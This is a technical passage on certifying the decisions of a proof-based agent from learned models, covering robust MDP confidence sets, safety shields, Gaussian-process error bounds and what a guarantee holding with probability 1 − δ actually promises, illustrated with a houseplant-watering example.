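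Rectangularity makes the bounds more pessimistic when one unknown quantity affects several pairs. Suppose an action pays p in one state and 1 − p in another, and the agent is equally likely to be in either. The expected pay is one half whatever p is. A rectangular set that allows any p between 0 and 1 also allows p to differ between the two states. The worst case is then p = 0 in the first state and p = 1 in the second, so the robust value is 0. The Mars rover in the previous section was a practical example, because the same two satellite channels affected every position. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) describes the general trade-off, in which sets that link the pairs give less conservative results but lead to harder problems.

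The robust Bellman step also doesn't account for what an agent will learn. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A policy that never adapts can guarantee only half of the possible reward, while one that tries an action and then sticks with the better of the two loses at most the first reward. The robust target theorem can reflect this advantage because M stays the same throughout. Step-by-step minimization lets nature swap the actions on every visit, so the advantage disappears.

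### Errors over a long horizon

A small error in each step can add up to a large error in the result. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh used in their analysis of the algorithm E3, limits how large. Suppose two models differ by at most r in L1 distance for every state-action pair. Then for any policy and any event that happens or fails to happen within H steps, the two models' probabilities for the event differ by at most

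H · r / 2

This follows from replacing one model with the other a step at a time. Each replacement moves at most r/2 of the probability, and H replacements turn one model into the other.

If utility is a sum of rewards, an early error can affect every later reward, so the bound grows with the square of the horizon H. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is r · H(H − 1)/4. Petrik and colleagues prove a version for discounted rewards, where each step's reward counts γ times as much as the one before. If rewards lie between −R and R, a policy's values in the two models differ by at most γ · R · r/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.99 and r = 0.1, this is 990R, although no policy's value can exceed 100R.

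The lemma gives a suggester a simple way to prove the robust target theorem. The suggester can calculate both sides with the observed frequencies and show that the action leads the fallback by at least H · r. That lead is enough because each side can be wrong by at most half of it. With r = 0.1, the required lead is 0.3 for three steps. Beyond ten steps it exceeds 1, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. The robust Bellman step usually gives a tighter bound because it accounts for where the errors would do harm.

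The bound on the chance of a rare disaster depends heavily on the kind of set. Suppose soggy soil kills the plant, and the soil never turned soggy in 2,062 trials of each pair that the owner's routine uses. The L1 set still allows a 5% chance of soggy soil each day, and at that rate the plant would die within 100 days with probability 99.4%.

An exact bound is much tighter. If the true chance of soggy soil is q, the chance of never seeing it in 2,062 trials is (1 − q)^2062, which is below 0.001 for any q above about 0.0033. Dividing δ = 0.01 equally among the ten pairs, as before, gives each pair 0.001, so a premise can cap the daily risk at 0.33%. (The earlier limit of 0.45% was higher because δ had to cover both ends of 50 intervals.) Over 100 days, that daily risk compounds to about 28%.

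Proving that the plant has at most a 1% chance of dying in 100 days requires a daily cap of about 0.01%, and so about 69,000 trials of each pair with no soggy mornings. For ten pairs and one plant, that is nearly 1,900 years of observations. The L1 set would need about 510 million trials per pair, because its radius shrinks only with the square root of the number of trials. With the exact bound, the number of trials is roughly the horizon times ln(1/0.001), divided by the acceptable risk, so doubling the horizon or halving the risk doubles the number of trials.

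The robust target theorem can be much easier to prove than an absolute limit on risk. Suppose watering today brings a small but certain benefit, and whether or not the owner waters, the soil will be moist tomorrow unless it turns soggy. The owner will then follow the same routine for the other 99 days. In any one model, those 99 days carry the same risk either way, so only today's risk counts against the benefit. The proof succeeds if the benefit is worth at least 0.33% of the plant's survival. The test with separate worst and best cases would compare a 72% chance of survival with a 100% chance, so the benefit would have to be worth at least 28%.

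### Transitions that never appear in the data

More trials lower the cap on the probability of an unseen transition but never bring it to zero, because a transition with probability q has a (1 − q)^n chance of not appearing in n trials, which is positive for every q below 1. This matters most for guarantees without a time limit. If a model in the set allows the same small risk of a crash every day, a crash is eventually certain in that model. Data alone therefore cannot support a proof that the plant will probably survive indefinitely.

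*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (Akshay, Bansal and Mahla, 2026) proves a related impossibility result for policies that are supposed to reach a target with probability 1. In its three-state example, the system moves from the middle state to the target with probability ε and otherwise stays where it is. If ε is above zero, the system eventually reaches the target with probability 1. Until the agent sees that move, the data look the same as if ε were zero and the target were out of reach. Seeing it with probability at least 1 − δ can take ln(δ)/ln(1 − ε) trials, which is about 3 million for δ = 0.05 and ε = one in a million. Because ε can be arbitrarily small, no sample size based only on δ and the numbers of states and actions is always enough. The same obstacle prevents a sampling-based verifier from checking a proposed certificate that the policy works.

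The usual way round this is to assume a minimum probability, p_min. The assumption is that every transition that can happen at all has at least this probability. An agent that tries a pair n times without seeing some next state can then conclude that the transition is impossible, with an error probability of at most (1 − p_min)^n. The required number of trials for an error allowance α is

n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p_min)

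If we assume p_min = 0.0034 for the houseplant and keep the allowance of 0.001 per pair, 2,062 clean trials are enough to conclude that soggy soil is impossible. The proven risk over 100 days falls from 28% to zero, and it stays at zero over any horizon. The data haven't changed, so the whole improvement comes from p_min, which somebody set by hand.

In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) use the assumption in a practical algorithm and defend it with examples. Scientists typically know bounds on the rates of chemical reactions, and a program can read a bound from the text of a model written in PRISM's input language. Akshay and colleagues call the assumption mild, and for engineered systems like these it often is. Such a bound is rarely available in an open environment. We can't tell from 2,062 uneventful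 mornings whether a burst pipe has a daily chance of 1 in 30,000 or can never happen, and the assumption rules out the first possibility.

Ashok and colleagues' algorithm estimates the best achievable probability of reaching a goal, and returns an interval that contains the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. It simulates a batch of runs, choosing actions that look promising so far, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to calculate a lower limit on the probability of each transition it has seen. For any state and action, these lower limits add up to less than 1. The algorithm counts the missing probability as certain success when computing an upper bound on success, and as certain failure when computing a lower bound. Suppose five tries of an action led once to the goal and four times to a dead end. With an error allowance of 0.1 per transition, the lower limits are 0 for the goal and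 0.32 for the dead end, so the chance of success is at most 0.68. The algorithm needs p_min to decide when a run that keeps circling among a few states will never leave them. After each calculation, it simulates more runs and recalculates with half the previous error allowance, so that the total never exceeds δ.

Ashok and colleagues tested the algorithm on 16 problems for 30 minutes each. Given only p_min, it produced an interval narrower than 0.1 on six problems and made no progress on five. When they also gave it the number of next states each action could lead to, it could stop looking for more once it had found them all. All 16 intervals were narrower than 0.1, and 15 were narrower than 0.01. Information about which transitions are possible therefore helped far more than a lower bound on their probabilities. For a proof-based agent, this suggests that a handwritten list of possible transitions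 could help more than additional data, if someone can vouch for the list.

An agent without a reliable p_min could guess its value. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that works in stages and halves its guess each time. The guess eventually drops below the true minimum, and with probability 1 the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some later stage onwards. But the algorithm cannot detect when it has reached that stage, so this guarantee does not help a verifier that has to accept or reject a premise now.

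### A shield built from learned intervals

The closest existing system to a proof-based agent with a learned premise is a shield, a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions and lets the agent choose freely among the rest. Earlier shields with formal guarantees needed the relevant transition probabilities in advance. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with Clopper-Pearson intervals learned from a simulator.

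The shield depends on a table β that gives, for each state, an upper bound on the probability of a violation if the agent acts as safely as possible from then on. Every state that is already a violation must have β = 1. In every other state, at least one action must keep the expected β of the next state at or below the current β, even under the worst distribution that the intervals allow. Any table that meets both conditions is a valid bound for an unlimited horizon. This makes β a certificate in the sense a proof-based agent needs, because an untrusted program can search for the table and a short trusted one can check it one state at a time.

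While the agent runs, the shield tracks a violation budget, which starts at the acceptable probability of a violation. Before each action, the agent assigns a new budget to every possible next state. The shield allows the action only if the worst-case expected budget is no more than the current one and each next state gets at least its β. If the budget is 1%, an action with a worst-case crash risk of 0.33% leaves at most 0.67% for the future, and three such actions leave almost nothing. An agent can therefore take a worthwhile risk and compensate by being more cautious later. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy the shield allows keeps the violation probability below the threshold if the true model is within the intervals.

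The experiments used two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world with bombs and a Pacman game. The overall confidence level was 0.95, and each state-action pair had between 10 and 20,000 samples. The robust shields met the safety threshold wherever they could be built. A shield that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward but frequently missed the threshold at small and moderate sample sizes. In a slippery version of Pacman, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no robust shield existed. With more data, the rewards under the robust shields approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes, averaged over three runs, so the experiments are a rough check, and the evidence for the shield comes mainly from the theorem.

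Unlike the robust target theorem, a shield keeps the risk below a fixed threshold without comparing the agent with a fallback, so it can allow an action that is safe enough but worse than doing nothing. Both can be checked with the same technique. The separate test succeeds if the suggester can show that the action's robust value is at least as high as an upper bound on the fallback's value, and two tables like β are enough to prove this.

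Akshay and colleagues use a different certificate, which assigns each state a rank, such as the expected number of steps to the target. The rank must fall by some minimum amount on average with every step. They calculate the ranks on a single estimated model, then check whether the certificate still holds despite the error in that model. If the rank falls by at least 1 per step in the estimate, the largest rank is B, and η is the sum of all the errors in the transition table, then the certificate is valid for the true model whenever η · B is less than 1. If p_min is known, an agent can always collect enough data to meet this condition, but the amount can grow exponentially with the number of steps needed to reach the target.

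The condition failed on three of their seven test problems. On a model with 100 states, η was only 0.01, but one rare transition raised B to 10,667, so η · B was about 107. The certificates were still valid on the true model in all seven cases, and Akshay and colleagues conclude that the condition is conservative. This gives a proof-based agent limited reassurance, because each test used one true model, made by altering the estimate slightly, while the robust target theorem has to hold for every model in the set. Checking the ranks against the worst distribution for each pair, as the shield does with β, would cover the whole set and would usually be less strict than multiplying the total error by the largest rank.

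### What the verifier can check

A proof checker can verify most of the argument, and the statistical theory is no longer a serious obstacle. Verification can start with the coverage theorem, by which the rule C captures the true model with probability at least 1 − δ if the data meet its assumptions. Lean's mathematical library and Isabelle's probability library both contain Hoeffding's inequality, and the Weissman inequality follows from it by a union bound. Bagnall and Stewart (2019) used the proof assistant Coq to verify error bounds for learned classifiers, and Vajjha and colleagues (2021) used it to verify that the standard algorithms for solving an MDP converge. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) notes that researchers have increasingly formalized such inequalities since the 2010s, often as groundwork for results in learning theory. *AI4SLT*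 (2026) contains Lean proofs about the concentration of Gaussian variables and the largest values of random processes, which is far more than a table of counts needs.

The coverage theorem is worth checking by machine because errors in this area are common. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) surveys the methods that statistical model checkers use and finds that many tools are wrong more often than they claim. A frequent cause is the textbook Wald interval, which relies on a normal approximation. With 50 runs and a stated confidence of 90%, its real coverage is below 90% for many values of the true probability. If an event has never occurred in the sample, the Wald interval is [0, 0], so a single run without a crash would imply that a crash is impossible.

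Less obvious mistakes matter too. The corrected Wilson interval performed well in Meggendorfer and colleagues' comparison of sample sizes, but Budde and colleagues class it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels for probabilities near 0 or 1. An agent would use it under those conditions to rule out a disaster. Even the Clopper-Pearson interval loses its guarantee if someone recalculates it after every sample and stops sampling as soon as it is narrow enough. Another reason for machine checking is that the conference version of Budde and colleagues' paper had two reversed inequalities, which they later corrected.

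The arithmetic is easier to check. Once the verifier has recomputed the confidence set from the log, it can check the table of robust values line by line.

The coverage theorem assumes independent draws from fixed distributions, but the verifier has only a list of rows such as "dry, watered, moist" and cannot check that they were produced this way. If someone had deleted every row in which the soil turned soggy, the remaining log would look like an unaltered one and would support a formally valid proof that watering is safe. Digital signatures can establish which sensor produced the rows and that nobody has altered them since, but not that the chance of soggy soil was the same every morning, or that only the soil's condition and the owner's choice affected it.

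## What changes when the dynamics are continuous and learned with Gaussian processes?

If the plant's owner replaces the five-point scale with a sensor that reads soil moisture to a hundredth of a percentage point, few readings ever recur. Nearly every state then has a count of zero or one, and sets built from such counts exclude almost nothing. Rounding the readings into bins would make counting useful again, but each quantity added to the state multiplies the number of bins. A drone with three position coordinates and three velocity coordinates, each divided into 20 bins, has 64 million states.

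To learn about states it has never visited, an agent needs an assumption that connects them to the ones it has. The usual assumption is smoothness, for example that watering soil at 30.12% moisture has nearly the same effect as watering it at 30.47%. The dynamics are then a function f from the current state and action to the next state. The confidence set becomes the band of functions that stay within a margin of error around an estimate at every point. Gaussian-process regression is a common way to compute the estimate and the margin.

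### Gaussian-process regression

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. A function drawn from it has jointly normal values at any finite list of points, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. The squared-exponential kernel is a popular choice:

k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length-scale ℓ sets how quickly the function can vary. Values at points much closer together than ℓ are almost equal, and values at points several length-scales apart are almost independent.

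Given noisy readings y at some points, the regression computes an estimate μ, called the posterior mean, and a standard deviation σ for every x:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

Here K is the matrix of kernel values between the measured points, k(x) lists the kernel values between x and those points, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the assumed noise variance. The estimate is a weighted sum of the readings. The standard deviation depends on the locations of the readings but not on their values.

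For example, the owner expects one watering to raise the moisture by 20 percentage points overnight. Let f(x) be the number of points by which the true rise exceeds 20 when the soil starts at x percent. The length-scale is 10 points, the sensor is never off by more than 0.2, and λ is 0.04. The owner has watered twice, and the measured excess was 0.8 starting from 30% and 0.4 starting from 40%. At 30%, the regression gives an estimate of 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.19. At 35%, where there is no reading, it gives 0.64 and 0.23. At 60%, it gives 0.00 and 0.99, almost the same as with no data.

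### A band that holds everywhere

A standard deviation computed from an assumed distribution doesn't by itself limit the error for the real f. Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, proved a theorem that does. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ β · σ(x) for all x, where β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))

The theorem sets λ slightly above 1. The bound is time-uniform, meaning it holds simultaneously for every number of measurements, so it requires no extra union bound over counts. It also holds when the agent chooses each measurement based on earlier ones.

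The number B is an upper limit on the norm of f in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains weighted sums of the bumps k(·, x′) and their limits. The norm measures how large and how wiggly a function is. With the squared-exponential kernel, a norm of at most B implies that f stays between −B and B and that its slope never exceeds B/ℓ.

R describes the noise, whose tails must be no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R. Noise that always stays between −R and R qualifies. The last quantity, γ, is the maximum information gain, the most that any choice of the same number of measurements could reduce uncertainty about f. For the squared-exponential kernel in d dimensions, it grows no faster than about (ln t)^(d+1) after t measurements. In the proof, B accounts for the error from smoothing the data, and the term with R accounts for the error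 from noise.

Srinivas and three co-authors published an earlier bound of this kind, with β = √(2B² + 300γ ln³(t/δ)). With B = 2, R = 1, γ = 10, t = 100 and δ = 0.01, their formula gives a β of about 1,530, and Chowdhury and Gopalan's gives 7.6.

Even the newer formula requires a numerical limit on γ, which is often hard to get. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, replaced γ with a quantity computed from the points actually measured. In the version given by Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, which adds a missing factor of 1/√λ, the formula for λ up to 1 is

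β = B + (R/√λ) · √(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

A verifier can compute this from the log, B, R and the kernel. With B = 2, R = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, the two waterings give a β of 5.91. The band is 0.77 ± 1.15 at 30% and 0.64 ± 1.37 at 35%. At 60% the margin is 5.84, which is useless because B already keeps f between −2 and 2. A hundred readings close to 30% would reduce the margin there to about 0.12.

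The exact calculation is slow for large datasets because computation time grows roughly with the cube of the number of readings. *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) derives a uniform bound for a faster approximation. It computes the margin after the data are collected, and notes that such bounds are typically less conservative than those based on information gain.

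The same μ and σ also have a Bayesian interpretation, which gives a narrower band. If f were drawn at random from the Gaussian process, f(x) would lie within 2σ(x) of μ(x) with probability about 95%. That probability is over random draws of f, and it applies to one x at a time. In Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem, f is fixed, the probability is over the noise in the data, and the band holds for all x together, which is the same kind of coverage as the sets built from counts have. Chowdhury and Gopalan describe the Gaussian process as only an aid to designing the algorithm.

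A function drawn from the Gaussian process usually doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumption. With a kernel like the squared exponential, every function in the kernel's space is a sum c₁φ₁ + c₂φ₂ + … of infinitely many fixed functions, and its squared norm is c₁² + c₂² + …. A random draw is a sum of the same form whose coefficients are independent standard normal variables, so each square averages 1 and the total grows without limit. The draw therefore has infinite norm with probability 1, which exceeds any bound B.

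### From a band to a theorem

Control engineers often prove that a system settles at a target by using a Lyapunov function v, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step from a state with v ≤ c lowers v, the system never leaves that region and keeps approaching the target. Berkenkamp, Turchetta, Schoellig and Krause applied this idea to a learned band in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017). Their method checks the decrease at grid points and uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change, to cover the states between them.

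In one dimension, let the target be 0 and v(x) = |x|. Suppose f has a Lipschitz constant of 2, so that |f(x)| − |x| changes by at most 3 per unit of x. If every state is within 0.01 of a grid point, it is enough to show at each grid point that

|μ(x)| + β · σ(x) < |x| − 0.03

The left side is the greatest distance from the target that any function in the band could produce. The test always fails within 0.03 of the target, so the theorem shows only that the system gets close. A verifier can easily check one grid point, but a six-dimensional grid with 100 points per dimension has a trillion.

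In the experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues improved a neural-network controller for a simulated inverted pendulum, and the pendulum never fell. But Fiedler and colleagues list the paper among several whose β was a constant chosen by hand. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method works with a β the theorem justifies.

Another approach turns the continuous system into a finite one. In *Formal verification of unknown dynamical systems via Gaussian process regression*, Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2022) divide the state space into cells. For each cell and action, they compute the largest σ in the cell and a region containing every value of μ. Widening the region by β times that σ gives all the places the true system could go. If the widened region fits inside another cell, the system must move there, and if it misses that cell completely, the system cannot move there. In practice,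 they adjust the margin for each pair of cells and convert the corresponding δ into a limit on the transition probability. The result is an interval MDP, which an existing model checker can solve with the robust Bellman step.

They tested the method on simulated two-dimensional systems with a measurement noise of 0.01. For a linear system, they used it to determine whether the system, starting from a given cell, would reach a goal before an obstacle with probability at least 95%. The method could determine this for some cells with 100 readings, and for more with 500 and 2,000. For a system that switches between two linear rules, 400 readings per rule were enough to find cells from which it stays inside the square whichever rule applies. A nonlinear system needed 2,000 readings, 16,384 cells and 91 hours of computation.

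Most of that time went into bounding the learned function over each cell. In a smaller problem with 1,601 cells, the bounding took 482 seconds and the final model checking took 0.2 seconds.

The 95% in these results comes from confidence in the regression. The underlying dynamics are deterministic and only the measurements are noisy, so with a single action, the path from a given start either succeeds or fails. A proof-based agent could instead accept the whole confidence band once, as a premise with failure probability δ. Its finite model would then list the cells that each cell can lead to, without probabilities.

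Many real systems have random dynamics, such as a drone in gusty wind. In *Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Badings, Romao and colleagues (2022) handle this case without a Gaussian process. They assume linear dynamics with parameters in a known range, such as a drone mass between 0.75 and 1.25 kg, and noise with an unknown distribution. For each noise sample, they compute a box containing every next state that the parameter range allows. The number of boxes entirely inside a cell gives a lower limit on the probability of moving there, and the number that touch the cell gives an upper limit. A union bound over all the intervals gives the overall confidence.

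This union bound raises each upper limit only slightly. With 480 cells and 480 actions, there could be 460,800 limits to cover. For a total failure probability of 0.01 and 20,000 noise samples, Hoeffding's inequality puts each upper limit only about 0.021 above the observed frequency.

The drone had to reach a position of at least 8 within 12 steps while keeping its speed below 10. Badings and colleagues used 480 cells and 20,000 noise samples, and made the noise almost zero to isolate the effect of the mass. For every mass in the range and every starting state, the simulated success probability was at least as high as the guaranteed one. When the mass was at the edge of the range, a controller designed for exactly 1 kg fell short of its guarantee from 6% of the starting states.

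In a second test, the controller had to keep five rooms within 2.5 °C of 21 °C for five hours. The state had ten dimensions, too many to divide into cells. Badings and colleagues therefore analysed each room separately and treated heat from the neighbouring rooms as a disturbance that could take any value in a fixed range. The finest division took eight minutes. Without this separation, the computer ran out of memory with only two rooms and the coarsest division.

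### Inputs that data cannot certify

An engineer can use a scale to check the handwritten premise about the range of the drone's mass, but no instrument measures the norm of f. Between any two readings, f could have a narrow spike, and a narrower spike of the same height has a larger norm. Data can therefore show that B is too small but never that it is large enough. For example, if the owner's two readings had been exact, every function through them would have a norm of at least 0.81, so any B below 0.81 would be too small.

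Jackson and colleagues tried to derive B from something easier to know, stating that the norm is at most the largest absolute value of f divided by the square root of the smallest kernel value in the region. A region with two points is a counterexample. If the kernel value between them is 0.9 and f is 1 at one point and −1 at the other, the formula gives a limit of 1.05, but the norm is 4.47. A function can stay within fixed limits however fast it oscillates, so its largest value alone cannot limit its norm.

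Their version of Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem also multiplies the whole of β by R/√λ, a factor the original doesn't have. The same factor appears in Jackson, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), *Safety Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Gaussian Process Regression*. With noise of 0.01 and λ just above 1, this factor makes the band about 100 times narrower. The formula cannot be correct as printed, because the band would shrink to nothing as the noise vanished, even where there are no readings.

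A proof checker would have rejected both steps, but it would not have caught a problem with the test systems. Each has at least one coordinate that follows an exactly linear rule, and Minh proved in 2010 that the squared-exponential kernel's space contains no polynomial other than zero. These linear functions therefore have infinite norm, and no B is valid. Jackson and colleagues defend the assumption that f belongs to the space on the ground that the space contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous one. Fiedler and colleagues agree that this makes the space rich enough to model most functions, but they consider it much more stringent to require that f itself belong to the space. An agent could use a nearby function with finite norm, but its proof would have to add a bound on the difference to the band, and someone would have to establish that bound.

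Practitioners often avoid the problem by choosing β directly, commonly as 2, 3 or 4. Fiedler and colleagues (2024) tested β = 2 on 100 random functions with norm 10, using the correct kernel and 10,000 datasets of 100 readings for each function. On average, the function left the band somewhere in 27% of the datasets. The standard deviation across runs was larger than this average, so the failure rate differed greatly between functions. The readings came from a quarter of the range on which they checked the band. Far from the data, the band was only about ±2, while functions with norm 10 can take much larger values.

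Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches for a machine's best setting while avoiding settings that perform below a safety threshold. With β = 2, it tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of 10,000 runs on a single test function. They acknowledge that heuristic values of β have worked on real robots. But SafeOpt is meant for situations where even one failure is unacceptable, so users can't tune β by watching for failures.

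Fiedler and colleagues (2021) tested values of β computed from their formula. With the correct kernel, 50 readings per dataset and δ between 0.1 and 0.0001, the band contained the function in every run. β ranged from 4.2 to 5.0, although the missing factor of 1/√λ would make these values too small if λ was below 1. In a control example, they learned an unknown friction force from 100 readings. At 99.9% confidence, the learned band left a controller much more room to operate than the handwritten limits on the force.

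The results were worse with the wrong length-scale. When the true length-scale was 0.2 and the regression assumed 0.5, the failure rate exceeded δ for 2 of 50 functions at δ = 0.1 and for 13 of 50 at δ = 0.0001. Lowering δ widens the band only slightly, so it gives little protection against a wrong kernel. When Fiedler and colleagues instead generated the test functions as weighted sums of kernel functions, a common method, the failure rate did not exceed δ for any function, so a simulation can make an unsafe kernel look safe.

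Assuming too short a length-scale is a safer mistake. Fiedler and colleagues state that the theorem still holds, but B may need to increase because a function can have a larger norm in the space with the shorter length-scale. The increase is at most a factor of √(true length-scale / assumed length-scale) for each dimension. A designer who doesn't know the length-scale could therefore use the shortest plausible one with a larger B, though this would widen the band. The theorem does not cover length-scales fitted to the data, which is how most software sets them. Fiedler and colleagues also proved a bound for any kernel within a known distance of the true one. In their test, this bound contained every function, but its average width was about 95, while a norm of 2 already confined the functions to a range of width 4.

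Other researchers have changed the assumptions about noise. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020) assumed a hard limit on the noise and derived error bounds that hold with certainty, so they need no δ. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) uses the variance of the noise instead of its largest possible value, which helps when large noise values are possible but rare. Both approaches still need a limit on the norm.

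Fiedler and colleagues' 2024 paper removes the norm from the safety argument. Their algorithm, LoSBO, uses the Gaussian process only to decide which settings look promising. To decide which are safe, it uses a known Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the noise. If a reading at x was y, then at any other point x′

f(x′) ≥ y − E − L · |x − x′|

In the houseplant example, B = 2 and ℓ = 10 imply L = 0.2, and E is 0.2. This inequality and the matching upper limit put f between 0.6 and 1.0 at 30% and between −0.4 and 1.6 at 35%. The Gaussian-process band gave −0.4 to 1.9 at 30% and −0.7 to 2.0 at 35%. With so few readings, the simpler argument gives narrower ranges, and they are certain to hold if L and E are right.

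L has the same logical weakness as B, because the steepest slope in the data is only a lower limit on the steepest slope of f. Estimating L by experiment also requires trying settings before anyone knows they are safe. But L is a maximum rate of change, which engineers can often reason about directly. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) suggests deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leaves practitioners to judge in each case whether the assumptions hold.

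## What does a proof that holds "with probability 1 − δ" promise?

Suppose the designer has good grounds for every assumption behind a confidence set, whether the set comes from counts or from a Gaussian process. With δ = 0.01, the suggester proves that watering the plant is at least as good as leaving it alone in every model in the set, and the verifier accepts the proof. Nothing the agent has proved supports the conclusion that watering is acceptable with probability 99%.

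The agent has proved that if the true model m is in C(d), watering is at least as good as the fallback. This theorem doesn't involve probability. The agent also has the coverage claim, that C(D) contains m with probability at least 0.99, but this describes only how often the rule C produces a set containing m over possible datasets. To conclude with 99% probability that watering is at least as good as the fallback, the agent would need the probability that C(d), the set computed from the one dataset it has, contains m, and the coverage claim doesn't establish that probability.

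### Coverage and belief

An artificial example shows the difference. To estimate the chance p that watering dry soil leaves it moist, the owner rolls a 20-sided die without looking at the plant. On a 1, the rule returns the empty set, and on any other number it returns the whole range from 0 to 1. The result contains p with probability exactly 95%, so the rule has valid 95% coverage. But anyone who sees the result knows whether it contains p, so they should never be 95% sure that it does.

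More natural rules can have the same defect. Suppose a moisture sensor always reads exactly one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability, and the owner takes five readings. If any two differ, the owner knows the true moisture is halfway between them. If all five agree, which happens with probability 1/16, the owner assumes they are too high and subtracts one point, which is right half the time. The rule therefore gives the right answer with probability 31/32, or about 97%, but an owner who gets five equal readings has only an even chance of being right.

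An empty set of models is also dangerous. The robust target theorem covers only the models in C(d), so if C(d) is empty, the theorem is true of every action, and a suggester could prove that flooding the plant is acceptable. A set built from counts alone always contains the table of observed frequencies, but it can become empty when a designer adds structural assumptions, as Schnitzer and colleagues did for the Mars rover. The verifier can guard against this by requiring the suggester to exhibit one model in the set. This doesn't weaken the guarantee, because a set that contains the true model is never empty.

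### The fallback minus δ

Coverage does support a weaker version of the original guarantee. Let v be the fallback's expected utility in the true model, and let V(D) be the expected utility of the action the agent takes after recording dataset D. All utilities lie between 0 and 1. On the good event, V(D) is at least v, because the agent either took the fallback or had a proof that applies to the true model. Otherwise V(D) could be as low as 0. Averaged over datasets, therefore,

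average of V(D) ≥ (1 − δ) · v ≥ v − δ

With a fallback worth 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the agent averages at least 0.495. The original design, with a true handwritten premise, guaranteed at least 0.5.

This guarantee holds for each possible m separately, so it doesn't depend on any opinion about which model is true. But it describes the design before the data come in. If a manufacturer collects fresh data for each of 10,000 watering machines, on average at most 100 of them will start with a false premise. If it collects data once and copies them into every machine, there is up to a 1% chance that all 10,000 will start with a false premise.

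How much a loss of 0.01 matters also depends on what the utility scale covers. It hardly matters if 0 means a dead houseplant, but a great deal if 0 means the end of the world, as in Fallenstein and Soares' remark about fallbacks.

The same reasoning applies to a limit on harm. Suppose the agent has proved that, in every model in the set, an action causes harm with probability at most ε. Harm can then occur in two ways: the premise is false, or the premise is true and the accepted risk materialises. The total probability is at most

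δ + ε

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.011, and more than 90% of it comes from δ. A proof that reduced ε to zero would lower the bound only to 0.010. Reducing δ to 0.0001 instead would lower it to 0.0011. In the five-state houseplant example, that would take about 2,983 observations of each state-action pair, up from 2,062. The shields that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested had an overall confidence of 0.95, so a shield with a 1% limit on violations would have a total bound of 6%.

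The bound assumes the worst outcome whenever a premise is false. But a confidence set that narrowly misses the true model will often still lead to good actions, unless the suggester seeks out actions that only a false premise would permit.

### Proofs with many premises

A proof may use several learned premises, each with its own chance of being false. The philosopher Ernest Adams called the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives his basic rule, which Patrick Suppes first established in 1966: the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of its premises' uncertainties. This follows from the union bound, since the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is. For a learned premise, the uncertainty is the probability, over possible datasets, that the method produces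 a false premise.

The sum is the tightest bound that holds in general. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, note that if an argument needs all of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can equal the sum. If the sum reaches 1, the conclusion can be certainly false, so an argument that needs 1,000 premises, each with uncertainty 0.001, can lose its entire guarantee.

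Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is a case where this happens. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the statement that a given ticket will lose has an uncertainty of 0.001. It seems reasonable to accept that statement for each ticket, but together the 1,000 statements imply that no ticket will win, which is false.

David Makinson's preface paradox is closer to the situation of an agent with learned premises. An author has good reasons to believe each statement in a book, but believes from experience that the book contains a mistake. Unlike the lottery statements, the book's statements could all be true. If 1,000 learned premises come from separate datasets and are independently false with probability 0.001 each, there is about a 37% chance that all of them are true. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, concludes that accepting a conjunction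 merely because one accepts each of its parts is unreliable. He explores a "lossy" version of this rule, and Adams's sum is one way to track the loss.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, and the proof for each depends on a different premise with uncertainty 0.001. The union bound on the probability that at least one premise is false is 1, so it gives the designer no guarantee. If all 1,000 proofs instead use one confidence set with δ = 0.001, the bound is 0.001, because Adams's sum counts each premise once, however many proofs use it. If the shared premise is true, all 1,000 conclusions are true.

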